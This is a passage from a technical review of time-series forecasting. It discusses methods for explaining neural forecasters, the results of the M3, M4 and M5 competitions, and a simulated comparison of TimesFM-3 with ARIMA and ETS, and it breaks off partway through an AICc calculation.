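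Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a forecast. Critics mainly argue that different weights can give the same result. If three past patches carry values of 10, 20 and 30, weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 produce 20, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. An explanation based on the first set would attribute the result to the first and third patches, which have no weight in the second set. Defenders reply that the network did use the first set, and that the explanation isn't false just because other weights would give the same result. The critics' objection would also count against every ETS decomposition.

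In a single-layer network, the weight on the March patch can be read as a weight on March sales. In a deep network it can't, because the representation of March that reaches a late layer already contains information from other months. Chen and Wang add that the weights describe how the model combines its inputs and are neither Granger tests nor measures of how a shock spreads. The weights also change with every window, whereas the coefficients of a vector autoregression stay the same, so an explanation of one forecast may not apply to the next. Changing March sales and running the network again is a safer way to find out how much they mattered.

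### Attribution

Companies often want to explain a network they already use, and replacing it with an interpretable one means training and testing a new model. Attribution methods leave the network unchanged and assign each input a contribution to the forecast.

The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a network forecasts 100 umbrellas when neutral values replace both the recent rise in sales and the current promotion. It forecasts 110 with the rise alone, 120 with the promotion alone and 140 with both. The promotion adds 20 if it enters first and 30 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The rise's value is 15, and the two values add up to the full difference of 40.

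With 90 days of input there are far too many orders to try, so software samples or approximates them. Some methods reduce the number by treating blocks of days, or groups of variables within a block, as single inputs. *TempShap* (2026) proposes a SHAP method for forecasts and cites evidence that saliency maps, which usually rank inputs by how sensitive the output is to them, confuse which variable mattered with when it mattered.

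Methods that explain a forecast by removing parts of the input need a "neutral" value to put in their place, and time series have no obvious one. Replacing a December week of shop sales with the yearly average creates a history that no shop would record, and the network's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) raises this problem for LIME, which explains a forecast by adding noise to its inputs. The noise can produce interest rates that are impossible given the rates before them. The review also warns that the explanation can change drastically from one date to the next while the model is stable.

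Adding up attributions can also mislead. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) studied a convolutional network trained on 174,685 grocery series from the Ecuadorian retailer Corporación Favorita. Positive and negative SHAP-style values could cancel when summed within a group of inputs. For an item that was almost always on promotion, the promotion's share could be near zero, as if the network ignored promotions.

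Kechyn's alternative starts from a neutral input, reveals one group of true inputs at a time and records how the forecast changes. These changes add up exactly to the forecast, but they depend on the order in which the groups are revealed, which Kechyn fixes in advance. In the umbrella example, the promotion would be credited with 20 if revealed first and 30 if revealed last. The Shapley average removes this dependence on order.

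### Surrogate models

Another approach is to fit a simple model to the network's forecasts and explain the simple model instead. *TS-MULE* (2021), an adaptation of LIME, divides the input window into segments, blanks out different combinations of them, runs the network on each altered window and fits a linear regression to the resulting forecasts. Each segment's coefficient serves as its importance. The result depends on where the segments begin and end, and there is no general rule for choosing these boundaries.

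LoMEF, also from 2021, uses surrogate models that forecasters already know. It fits a model such as ETS to a global network's forecasts for one series, or for resampled versions of that series. A planner can then read a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern from the fitted model, even though the network has no such components.

A surrogate can explain a network's forecasts only as well as it matches the network, and the match varies by dataset. *NVExplain* (2026) reports that explanations based on surrogates worked well on hourly data from an electricity transformer but were less faithful on exchange rates, influenza cases and weather. This is a problem for users because a simple surrogate is likely to fail where the network does something a simple model can't.

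### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the network. The usual check is a deletion test. The tester masks the inputs in order of the importance the explanation assigns them, and measures how fast the forecast changes. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should change faster than when the inputs are masked in random order. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input, reveals the most important parts first and measures how fast the original forecast returns.

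Kechyn ran deletion and insertion tests on 30 grocery series. The ranked order beat a random order by an average of 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both gaps were statistically significant. But the gaps varied widely across series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps were normally distributed, the ranked order would do worse than a random one on roughly one series in four in the insertion test. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful over many series taken together, not that each explanation is faithful.

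A random order is also easy to beat. Recent days usually matter most in a sales forecast, so a rule that ranked days by recency would probably beat it too. The ranking of individual days seems to have come from the SHAP-style estimator, because Kechyn repeated the tests with different random SHAP settings. If so, the tests provide little evidence about the contributions of whole groups, which are what a planner would see.

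Kechyn's further analysis used a reasonably faithful attribution to compare promotion days with ordinary days in 40 series that had a fair mix of both. The median series had almost the same attribution on both kinds of day, with a ratio of 1.02, and only about a fifth had a ratio above 2. This fits the modest benefit of promotion data, which lowered the network's error from 0.6137 to 0.6102. However, the network received data only on past promotions, so it could not account for promotions on the days being forecast.

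A stricter test needs data for which the right explanation is known. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) added an artificial price effect to the data and used a surrogate model based on decision trees to explain the forecasts of a combination of models. The estimated effects had a correlation of 0.961 with the true ones, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were halved. Explaining effects that arise only when two inputs occur together remains an unsolved problem.

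A test of explanation methods can be biased even when the correct answers are known. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) planted patterns in synthetic data and located them better than rival methods did, but the patterns were groups of variables over segments of time, which is the structure the method assumes. The paper acknowledges that this may favour the method.

### What pretrained forecasters represent

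Attribution methods work from outside the network. Since 2024, researchers have also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, in pretrained forecasters.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a regression that predicts a known property of a series, such as its slope, from the network's hidden states. A researcher fits it on thousands of generated series whose slopes are known. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, used probes to test for seven kinds of pattern in two pretrained forecasters, Chronos and MOMENT. Trends, level shifts and dependence on the previous value were easy to recover, mostly by the second layer. Changes in variance became clearer in deeper layers. Frequencies and stretched waves were the hardest to recover. Probes trained on single patterns did worse on mixtures.

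A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal representations. The input also contained that information, and a flexible enough probe could compute a slope from the raw series. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) therefore compares its probes with models trained directly on the same raw data.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested whether networks use the properties they represent when they forecast. They generated pairs of histories with identical noise that differed in one property, such as the slope. If one umbrella series grows by 1.5 a month and its twin by 2.5, the gap between the two forecasts should widen by 1 a month. They tested seven properties in nine pretrained forecasters, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. In 42 of the 63 combinations, a linear probe recovered the property more than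 95% as well as a reference method that knew the type of process and its noise. But the median forecast response was 0.46 of the reference response. At that ratio, the gap between the umbrella forecasts would widen by about 0.46 a month instead of 1. Three models responded to a steeper slope in the wrong direction.

This is strong evidence against treating a readable hidden state as an explanation of the forecast. A planner could use a probe to find the correct growth rate in the network's hidden state and still receive a forecast that barely depends on it. Yang and colleagues traced this mismatch to the direction in which the hidden state moves. They could produce the correct response by editing the state directly, but changing the input often moved the state in a different direction.

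### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests only for properties the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the hidden states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to label the features and see what changes when they switch one off.

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained such autoencoders on six points in a Chronos model with 710 million parameters. In 392 experiments, Mishra removed one feature at a time, and every removal made the forecast worse. Removing features from the middle of the encoder, the half of the network that processes the history, harmed the forecast most. Many of the labelled features there respond to sudden changes in level. Mishra concludes that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns. However, the forecasts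 all used one family of electricity-transformer data, and 82.8% of the features had no label.

The perfect record may be less impressive than it looks. In the largest run, removing any one of 200 features from the final encoder layer raised the error by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. The 200 features are unlikely to be equally important, so most of the rise more plausibly came from replacing the network's hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which happens whichever feature is removed. When Mishra removed 64 features from that layer cumulatively, the forecasts improved.

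In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) found much weaker effects in a one-layer version of PatchTST. Multiplying each of the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations of the data. The network was far smaller than Chronos and trained on one dataset at a time, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Yıldırım also cites a finding that autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from networks with random, untrained weights, which is a reason to be wary of judging features by how meaningful they look.

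Even a better autoencoder can produce features whose meaning is unclear. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) proposes a design for time series that reconstructed PatchTST's hidden states more accurately than the four other designs tested. It also preserved the forecasts best, with errors 4% to 26% lower than those of the next-best design on three datasets. But the results were mixed when Liu and Xie checked whether its features tracked measurable properties of the data, such as slope or volatility. They conclude that accurate reconstruction is necessary but does not show that a feature means anything.

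### Editing a forecast from the inside

Researchers can also change a network's hidden states and see how the forecast changes. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) recorded the typical hidden states of MOMENT and Chronos for sine waves and for constant series. They subtracted the constant-series states from the sine-wave states and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden states while the network processed a constant series, which pushed the forecast towards a wave. *SteerCast* (2026) refines forecasts with similar edits, using the difference between the hidden states for the true continuation of a series and those for the network's own prediction.

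In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) altered the hidden states of Toto and Chronos as the models processed 128-day histories of the Nasdaq-100 index from three crashes and three calm periods. When they replaced the mean and standard deviation of a calm period's hidden states with those from a crash, the forecast turned sharply down. Replacing a crash's statistics with those from a calm period had the opposite effect. Statistics from the 2000 crash produced the steepest declines, followed by those from 2008 and then 2020.

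Sanyal and colleagues see this as evidence that the networks have learned a concept of a market crash. But prices had been falling and volatile before each forecast, and the hidden states would reflect this even in a network that only continues recent movements, so this more modest explanation fits equally well. The edits show that hidden states control the forecast, which may be useful for stress tests, but they don't explain why the network made a particular forecast from unedited data.

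### Testing behaviour directly

When the inside of a network is hard to read, a user can instead test how its forecasts respond to controlled changes. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue for such tests by comparing forecasters with drugs and car parts, which manufacturers test under controlled conditions before trying them in realistic ones. A benchmark score, like a test drive, shows how well a model did but not what caused the result. They argue that controlled tests matter more for pretrained forecasters because a single model's flaws affect thousands of users.

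One study compared Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six types of generated series, using 200 past points to forecast the next 200. It changed one property of the series at a time while keeping the noise the same. Both models reliably preserved trends and regular waves in some settings. TimesFM-2.5 consistently underestimated the drift of a random walk. Both models failed abruptly on series whose trend reverses at fixed intervals, and TimesFM-2.5 also failed on series that build up to a threshold and then collapse.

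The tests themselves may cause some of these failures. Jander and colleagues report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay near its last value, but they compared noisy histories with smooth forecasts. When a series depends only weakly on its past, the best forecast soon settles at the mean, and a nearly flat line always looks persistent. The threshold series rise by about 0.24 a step, so they reach only about 48 in 200 steps. Histories with thresholds of 50, 75 or 100 therefore contain no collapse, and no forecaster could infer one. Yang and colleagues use a safer approach, comparing each network's forecast with what a well-informed forecaster could have predicted from the same history.

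A retailer can easily run a small version of this test by adding 10 to last month's umbrella sales and running the network again. The change in the output shows how that forecast responds to last month's sales, as $\alpha+2\beta$ does for ETS. But $\alpha+2\beta$ applies to every sales history, while the network may respond differently to 10 extra umbrellas in December, or to 20.

Tests of past errors also work for any forecaster. If a network's one-step errors a year apart are correlated, it too has missed part of the yearly pattern. The remedy is less clear than for a state-space model, because nobody can add a seasonal state to a pretrained network. Ebrahim and colleagues measured a decline in TimesFM-3's performance at long horizons but could not explain it.

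### Whether explanations help people

Many companies let planners adjust forecasts by hand, so an explanation might be valuable if it led to better adjustments. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) tested this with 230 online workers, selected because they had or wanted management or sales roles. Each acted as a product manager and reviewed 14-day forecasts for three Walmart food products. The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and the effects of events. One group saw only the forecast, another also saw its components, and a further group could adjust the components. For Memorial Day, for example, the components were a level of 72, a yearly effect of −28.4, a Monday effect of −16.5 and a holiday effect of +43.1, which add up to about 70.

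| Display | Forecasts adjusted | Error relative to Prophet alone | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Components visible | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

All three groups made the forecasts worse on average, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Seeing the components reduced the number and size of adjustments and made very bad results rarer. Being able to change the components led to the most erratic results, since redrawing a line or dragging a weekday effect can easily produce a huge adjustment. People who could change the components also reported understanding the model least, while those who received no explanation were the most satisfied.

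The experiment was a hard test for transparency. Participants had no information about the products beyond the data given to Prophet, so they had little chance of improving its forecasts. But they earned a bonus for improvements and faced no penalty for making forecasts worse, which encouraged them to adjust anyway. On average, adjustments improved the forecasts only for products where Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing.

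Planners may know things a forecasting algorithm does not, though the evidence is mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found that large downward adjustments usually helped, but found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92%. Neither study isolates the effect of explaining a forecast. In *The Impact of Explanatory Strategies on Employee Trust in Algorithmic Forecasts*, Röder and Seiter (2025) registered an experiment that compares two kinds of explanation, but it measures whether people seek advice from a superior, not whether their forecasts improve.

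### Readable parameters or tested behaviour

Some argue that when someone must justify a decision, the model behind it should be transparent. Suppose a hospital closes a ward because a model forecasts fewer patients. Staff who object want to know why this forecast is low, and hearing that the model did well on 100 other tasks doesn't help them much. With ETS, the hospital can show the level, trend and seasonal effect, and anyone can recompute the result. It can also work out how the model responds to any history, including ones nobody has tested. An attribution for a neural network offers less, because a method that is faithful on average may still explain this forecast wrongly.

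The opposing view is that testing a model's behaviour can replace reading its parameters. Parameters describe the model's arithmetic but don't guarantee that the model suits the series it forecasts. The ETS intervals that Hyndman tested came from fully readable equations, yet they were much too narrow, and only a test on later data could reveal this. In practice, nobody reads the parameters of 5,000 product models each month. A retailer ordering stock learns within weeks whether the forecasts were good. For this purpose, a record of errors, together with tests that change the input in a controlled way, is more useful than a decomposition that few people look at.

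Whether a forecast needs a transparent model or only a well-tested one depends on the decision it supports. When a person can demand reasons for a single forecast, or when the outcome will come too late to correct a mistake, a transparent model has a real advantage that may justify a small loss of accuracy. When decisions are frequent and errors soon become visible, testing is enough, provided that it covers the user's own kind of data. A company that relies on tests also has to repeat them whenever the developer releases a new version of the network, because the old results apply to a version it no longer uses.

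## Forecasting competitions from M3 to M5

Researchers who compare forecasting methods may set up their own method more carefully than its rivals. Competitions reduce this problem because each entrant submits forecasts from a method they know well. The organisers publish the earlier values of many series and hold back the later ones. The best-known competitions are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982.

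### M3 and the Theta method

The results of the third competition, M3, appeared in 2000. It had 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others. Entrants forecast 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead without covariates. The main score was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome:

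$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat y_t|)/2}$$

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) point out in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that, despite its name, the measure favours forecasts that are too high. If 100 umbrellas sell, a forecast of 120 has an error of 18.2%, but a forecast of 80 has an error of 22.2%.

The Theta method had the lowest average sMAPE. It removes any seasonal pattern, fits a straight line to the whole history, and applies simple exponential smoothing with a constant growth of half the line's slope, $\hat\tau$:

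$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+\tfrac{1}{2}\hat\tau h$$

If umbrella sales have a level of 105 and the trend line rises by 2 a month, the forecast for twelve months ahead is 117, because it adds only half the slope each month. Adding the full slope would give 129.

Halving the slope is reasonable because a fitted slope is partly noise, and even a real trend may not last. Suppose that future growth rates vary around zero from series to series, and that the error in predicting them from past slopes has the same variance. The partial-pooling formula then gives the fitted slope a weight of one half. Castle and colleagues list damping trends first among their principles for economic forecasting.

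Theta's lead in M3 was small. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the M3 scores as 13.05% for Theta, 13.51% for the average of three exponential smoothing methods, and 15.46% for Naive 2, which applies the naive forecast after removing the seasonal pattern.

### The 2018 test of machine learning

An automated neural network finished about average in M3. In a later contest on some of the monthly series, none of the 22 neural and related methods beat Theta. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, published a larger test in 2018. They took 1,045 monthly M3 series with 81 to 126 months of history, held back the last 18 months, and compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods. These are some of the sMAPE values:

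| Method | One month ahead | Average over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.12 | 11.26 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 7.19 | 11.28 |
| Theta | 7.23 | 10.89 |
| Naive 2 | 8.58 | 12.77 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17 | 12.09 |
| Standard neural network | 8.39 | 12.29 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 11.67 | not tested |

The gap was narrower on MASE. Over 18 months, the Bayesian network scored 0.93, close to ETS's 0.92 and slightly better than two of the simpler exponential smoothing methods.

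Critics objected that each network trained on only one short series. The LSTM had six units and therefore about 200 weights, more than there were months in any series. It fitted the past more closely than ARIMA did, but its forecasts were far less accurate, the usual sign of overfitting.

The standard network also took at most the last five months as input, so it had no direct way to learn a yearly pattern. Removing the seasonal pattern before training lowered its one-month error from 9.15 to 8.16. The test is good evidence against fitting a small network to a single monthly series, but it included no global networks.

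### M4

M4 followed in 2018 with 100,000 series, 95% of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' full report, compares 61 methods, including benchmarks. A method's overall score is the average of its sMAPE and MASE, each first divided by the corresponding Naive 2 value.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (1st) | 11.37 | 1.54 | 0.821 |
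| Learned combination (2nd) | 11.72 | 1.55 | 0.838 |
| Median of four statistical models (6th) | 11.89 | 1.57 | 0.848 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 1.70 | 0.897 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 12.56 | 1.66 | 0.898 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 12.89 | 1.68 | 0.915 |
| Naive 2 | 13.56 | 1.91 | 1.000 |

The design of Smyl's hybrid, ES-RNN, suited the data. The organisers had removed the dates, so a network could not tell which observations were from December, and the series came from many sources with different seasonal patterns. Smyl argues that a network cannot learn seasonality effectively under these conditions. ES-RNN avoided the problem by estimating seasonality separately for each series.

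The second-placed method also learned across series. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory* describes it as a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. A machine-learning algorithm set the weights, after training on held-back data to minimise the error of the combined forecast. The weights depended on features of each series, so a strongly trending series could get a different mix from a noisy one.

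Only one of the six pure machine-learning entries in M4 beat Naive 2, and none beat the average of three smoothing methods. Later work suggests that this was a weakness of those entries and not of neural networks in general. In 2019, Oreshkin and colleagues reported an overall score of 0.795 on the M4 data for N-BEATS, which has no exponential smoothing component. The test values were public by then, so this was not a blind test like the competition.

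Combining statistical models achieved much of the winner's improvement over a single statistical model, without any neural network. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes the sixth-placed entry, which took the median of forecasts from ETS, ARIMA, a version of Theta and another form of exponential smoothing. ETS alone had an sMAPE of about 12.7, which was 7.1% higher than the combination's. The combination achieved about 60% of the improvement from ETS to Smyl's hybrid. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, which limits the damage when one model fails badly on a series. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

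M4 also scored 95% prediction intervals. The interval score adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside it, so it penalises both wide intervals and misses. Coverage was within about 0.2 percentage points of 95% for Smyl's intervals and within about 1 point for the second-placed team's. According to the University of Nicosia, every earlier method the organisers knew of had considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

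This is probably because Smyl's networks output the lower and upper bounds directly and were trained on a version of the interval score, using past outcomes from many series. The forecast errors in training included those caused by poor parameter estimates and wrong model forms, which the standard formulas leave out, so the networks learned wider bounds. But accurate coverage across 100,000 series doesn't guarantee it for any particular kind of series.

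The top two methods needed about 6 and 32 days of computing, while the naive forecast needed 12 seconds, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Petropoulos and Svetunkov's combination took about 4 seconds for one series with 20 years of monthly data.

M4's large number of series may not have made its ranking of methods as reliable as it seems. Castle and colleagues used simple methods to forecast the yearly series from several origins. Average accuracy varied from one origin to the next about as much with M4's 23,000 yearly series as with M3's 645, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed.

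### Global networks on the M3 data

The 2022 study by Makridakis and colleagues addressed the main objection to the 2018 test by training networks on many series together. It used four designs: DeepAR, a feed-forward network, a transformer and WaveNet, which other researchers had developed to generate audio. Makridakis and colleagues trained 50 networks of each design and took the median forecast, both for each design and for all 200 networks. The sMAPE values for all 3,003 M3 series were:

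| Method | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| All 200 networks | 12.27 |
| DeepAR | 12.71 |
| Median of ETS and ARIMA | 13.04 |
| Theta | 13.05 |
| Feed-forward network | 13.37 |
| Transformer | 13.42 |
| WaveNet | 13.96 |
| Pooled linear regression | 16.99 |

The full set of networks beat the median of ETS and ARIMA by 5.9%, and by 6.7% when the test was repeated from two forecast origins. But three of the four designs did worse than Theta on their own, even after averaging 50 networks each, so averaging different designs was essential to the result. Every pair of network designs also beat the statistical pair, by 0.4% to 6.1%, so the gain did not come only from combining four designs against two statistical models.

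Pooling alone does not explain the gain either, since the pooled linear regression was the least accurate method. It did reasonably well on yearly series but very badly on quarterly and monthly ones, where seasonal patterns differ between series. This matches Montero-Manso and Hyndman's results on the monthly M3 data.

Makridakis and colleagues emphasise monthly series in their abstract, but they report larger percentage gains on yearly (7.3%) and quarterly (7.5%) series than on monthly ones (5.5%). The networks' relative performance varies more clearly with the forecast horizon. On the 1,045 series from the 2018 test, the networks were 8.1% worse than the statistical pair one month ahead and 8.5% better at 13 to 18 months.

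They attribute this to the errors each method minimises. ETS and ARIMA software chooses parameters that minimise one-step errors, whereas many networks are trained on the whole horizon. To test this, they fitted Holt's linear method once to minimise one-step errors and once to minimise the average error over 18 steps. The second version forecast worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Statistical models may therefore be able to gain some of the networks' long-range advantage if software fits them differently. The explanation fits the feed-forward network better than DeepAR, which is trained to forecast one step at a time and was the best single design at both short and long horizons on the full M3 data.

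The gains required much more computation. For the 1,045 series, training and running the 200 networks took 20,680 minutes, more than 14 days, compared with 78 minutes for ETS and ARIMA together. Tuning the networks took another 7,289 hours. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computation.

### M5

Unlike the earlier competitions, M5, held in 2020, used only daily sales series from one retailer, Walmart, with known dates, product categories, prices and special events. The score averaged RMSSE over twelve levels of aggregation, from single products in single stores to the whole chain, and gave more weight to series with a higher sales value.

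The winning entry among 5,507 teams used LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. The winner trained 220 such models, each on all the products in a store or in one of its categories or departments, and averaged six of them for each series. Its score of 0.520 was 22% better than the 0.671 of the organisers' best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing on each product in each store and added up the forecasts. Only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark.

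Pooling mattered more here than the choice between trees and networks. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks and scored 0.536, only 3% behind the winner and 20% ahead of the benchmark. The second-placed team combined the two approaches by adjusting its tree forecasts to match N-BEATS forecasts of the totals. The adjustment may have helped because tree forecasts cannot follow total sales above their past range.

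However, M5 does not isolate the effect of pooling, because the leading entries also used prices, events and many carefully chosen summaries of past sales, which the smoothing benchmark did not use. Two of the organisers' other benchmarks, a pooled neural network and a pooled random forest, used much simpler inputs and did worse than exponential smoothing. A retailer that pools its series without choosing its inputs carefully might therefore gain nothing.

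The gains were also uneven. They were large at higher levels of aggregation, but for individual products in individual stores, the winner was only about 3% more accurate than the smoothing benchmark, because most of the variation in such sales is noise that no method can predict. The results came from one chain's sales in a single 28-day test period, so luck may have affected the exact ranking.

### What changed between the contests

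| | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 3,003 | 100,000 | 42,840, including totals |
| Kind of data | Mostly business and economic | Mostly business and economic, without dates | Daily sales of one retailer |
| Covariates | None | None | Prices, events and others |
| Leading method | Local | Partly global | Global |
| Lead over exponential smoothing | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The last row compares the winner with the average of three smoothing methods in M3 and M4, and with the best smoothing benchmark in M5. The contests used different scores, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, the winner's growing lead is consistent with the differences between the datasets. M3 had few series and no covariates, so a flexible model could learn little that a damped trend did not already capture. M4 had enough series for a model to learn how trends usually continue, but their dates were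 unknown and differed, which, as Castle and colleagues note, ruled out using one series to forecast another. In M5, the products shared dates, shops and events, and the covariates contained information that was missing from past sales.

Stronger baselines make a win more informative. In M4, the winner's lead over the median of four statistical models' forecasts was 3%, much smaller than its lead over any one of those models.

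### Linear layers against transformers

Research papers choose their own baselines, and those on transformers for long horizons often chose weak ones. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five transformers with a single linear layer. The layer forecasts every future step as a weighted sum of the past values:

$$\hat{\mathbf y}=W\mathbf x+\mathbf b$$

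With 336 past points and a horizon of 96, $W$ has 32,256 weights, which all the series in a dataset share. The model is therefore a pooled linear autoregression with a separate set of coefficients for each step of the horizon. One variant first subtracts the last value from the series, and another splits the series into a smooth trend and a remainder.

On nine datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates, these models beat the transformers in nearly every test. Their errors were often 20% to 50% lower than those of FEDformer, the strongest transformer in the comparison. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers' advantage in earlier papers came from forecasting the whole horizon directly, while the baselines fed their own forecasts back in as inputs. Makridakis and colleagues tested a similar explanation with Holt's method.

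Another experiment suggested that the transformers made little use of the order of past values. Randomly shuffling those values barely changed the transformers' errors on exchange rates, even though the latest rate is the most useful value for forecasting such a series. Shuffling increased the linear model's errors, as it should for a model that uses the order.

The result applies to those designs, not to all transformers. PatchTST, also a transformer, had lower errors than the linear models on most of the same datasets. Pretrained forecasters, which users do not have to train, have since changed the comparison again.

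## A controlled comparison on simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 new series after Google had released TimesFM-3, so that no forecaster could have seen the test data in training. TimesFM-3 may still have trained on series from the same types of process, because its training data included synthetic series that Google has not documented. The first TimesFM trained on mixtures of piecewise linear trends, sine and cosine waves, and ARMA series, according to the survey *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025). One of the eleven generators of training data in *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) simulates seasonal ARIMA processes. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), networks trained only on simulated seasonal ARIMA series forecast a public benchmark more accurately than AutoARIMA.

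Ebrahim and colleagues compared series of similar difficulty to look for signs that TimesFM-3 benefited from familiarity with similar training data. Its advantage over AutoARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on processes that no standard statistical model describes correctly. Familiarity could explain the larger advantage, since synthetic training data often contain similar jumps and bends. But AutoARIMA should do worse on such processes whatever TimesFM-3 trained on, so the result doesn't establish whether familiarity played a role.

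### Nine known processes

| Process | Correct statistical model |
|---|---|
| Each value depends on the previous one | ARIMA |
| Each value depends on the previous value and error | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA, with a 12-month pattern that drifts | ARIMA |
| Additive ETS with trend and a 12-month season | ETS |
| Level with one sudden jump | Neither |
| S-shaped growth towards a ceiling | Neither |
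| Sales in only 30% of periods | Neither |
| Dependence on the previous value, with changing noise variance | ARIMA, for the mean only |

For each process, Ebrahim and colleagues generated 200 series at each of four lengths: 24, 48, 96 and 200 points. Every method forecast the next 12 points. The nine processes and four lengths make 36 scenarios.

TimesFM-3 was compared with seasonal naive, Theta, automatic ETS, AutoARIMA and the average of the last three methods' forecasts. The statistical methods received the true seasonal period, as they would from an analyst who knows that the data are monthly, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. For the seven processes without a season, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the last value.

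The team fixed the processes, methods, tests and five hypotheses in a protocol. According to timestamps on their own computer, they finished it 22 minutes before the first forecast, and they published it a day later. Outsiders cannot verify this order, but none of the five hypotheses held without qualification, so there is little reason to suspect that anyone wrote them to fit the results. For example, the first hypothesis was that correct statistical models would have their largest lead over TimesFM-3 on series of 24 points, but TimesFM-3 was usually ahead at that length.

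### Typical and worst results

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 scenarios, AutoARIMA in 10, and the other statistical methods in the remaining 10. In separate paired tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than the average of three methods in 27 scenarios and significantly less accurate in 3. Compared with AutoARIMA, it was significantly more accurate in 11 scenarios and significantly less accurate in 9, with no significant difference in the other 16. The two may still differ in those 16 scenarios, because the tests were unlikely to detect differences below about 6%.

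The study's most striking result concerns failures. For each scenario, Ebrahim and colleagues divided a method's average MASE by that of the best method:

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst, excluding seasonal series with 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
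| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA had similar errors in a typical scenario. In its worst scenario, AutoARIMA had more than twice the error of the best method, while TimesFM-3's error was never more than 31% higher than the best method's.

### A correct model needs enough data

AutoARIMA and automatic ETS did worst on seasonal series with only two cycles, even when the series came from a model in their own family. On 24-point series generated by an additive ETS model, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. It selected a non-seasonal model for all 200 of these series, and AutoARIMA did the same for every 24-point series from both seasonal processes.

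The equivalent programs in R failed in the same way, and their source code shows why. The ARIMA program, *R/newarima2.R*, limits the seasonal orders to the number of observations divided by three times the period, rounded down. For 24 monthly observations, this is 24/36, which rounds down to zero. The program also excludes seasonal differencing unless the series is longer than two cycles. It therefore cannot choose a seasonal model for a series of this length, however strong the seasonality is.

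The ETS program, *R/ets.R*, does try seasonal models at this length, but it ranks them by AICc. The simplest additive seasonal model has 15 estimated quantities, including the noise variance, so its penalty is

$$2\times15+\frac{2\times15\times16}{24-15-1}=90$$

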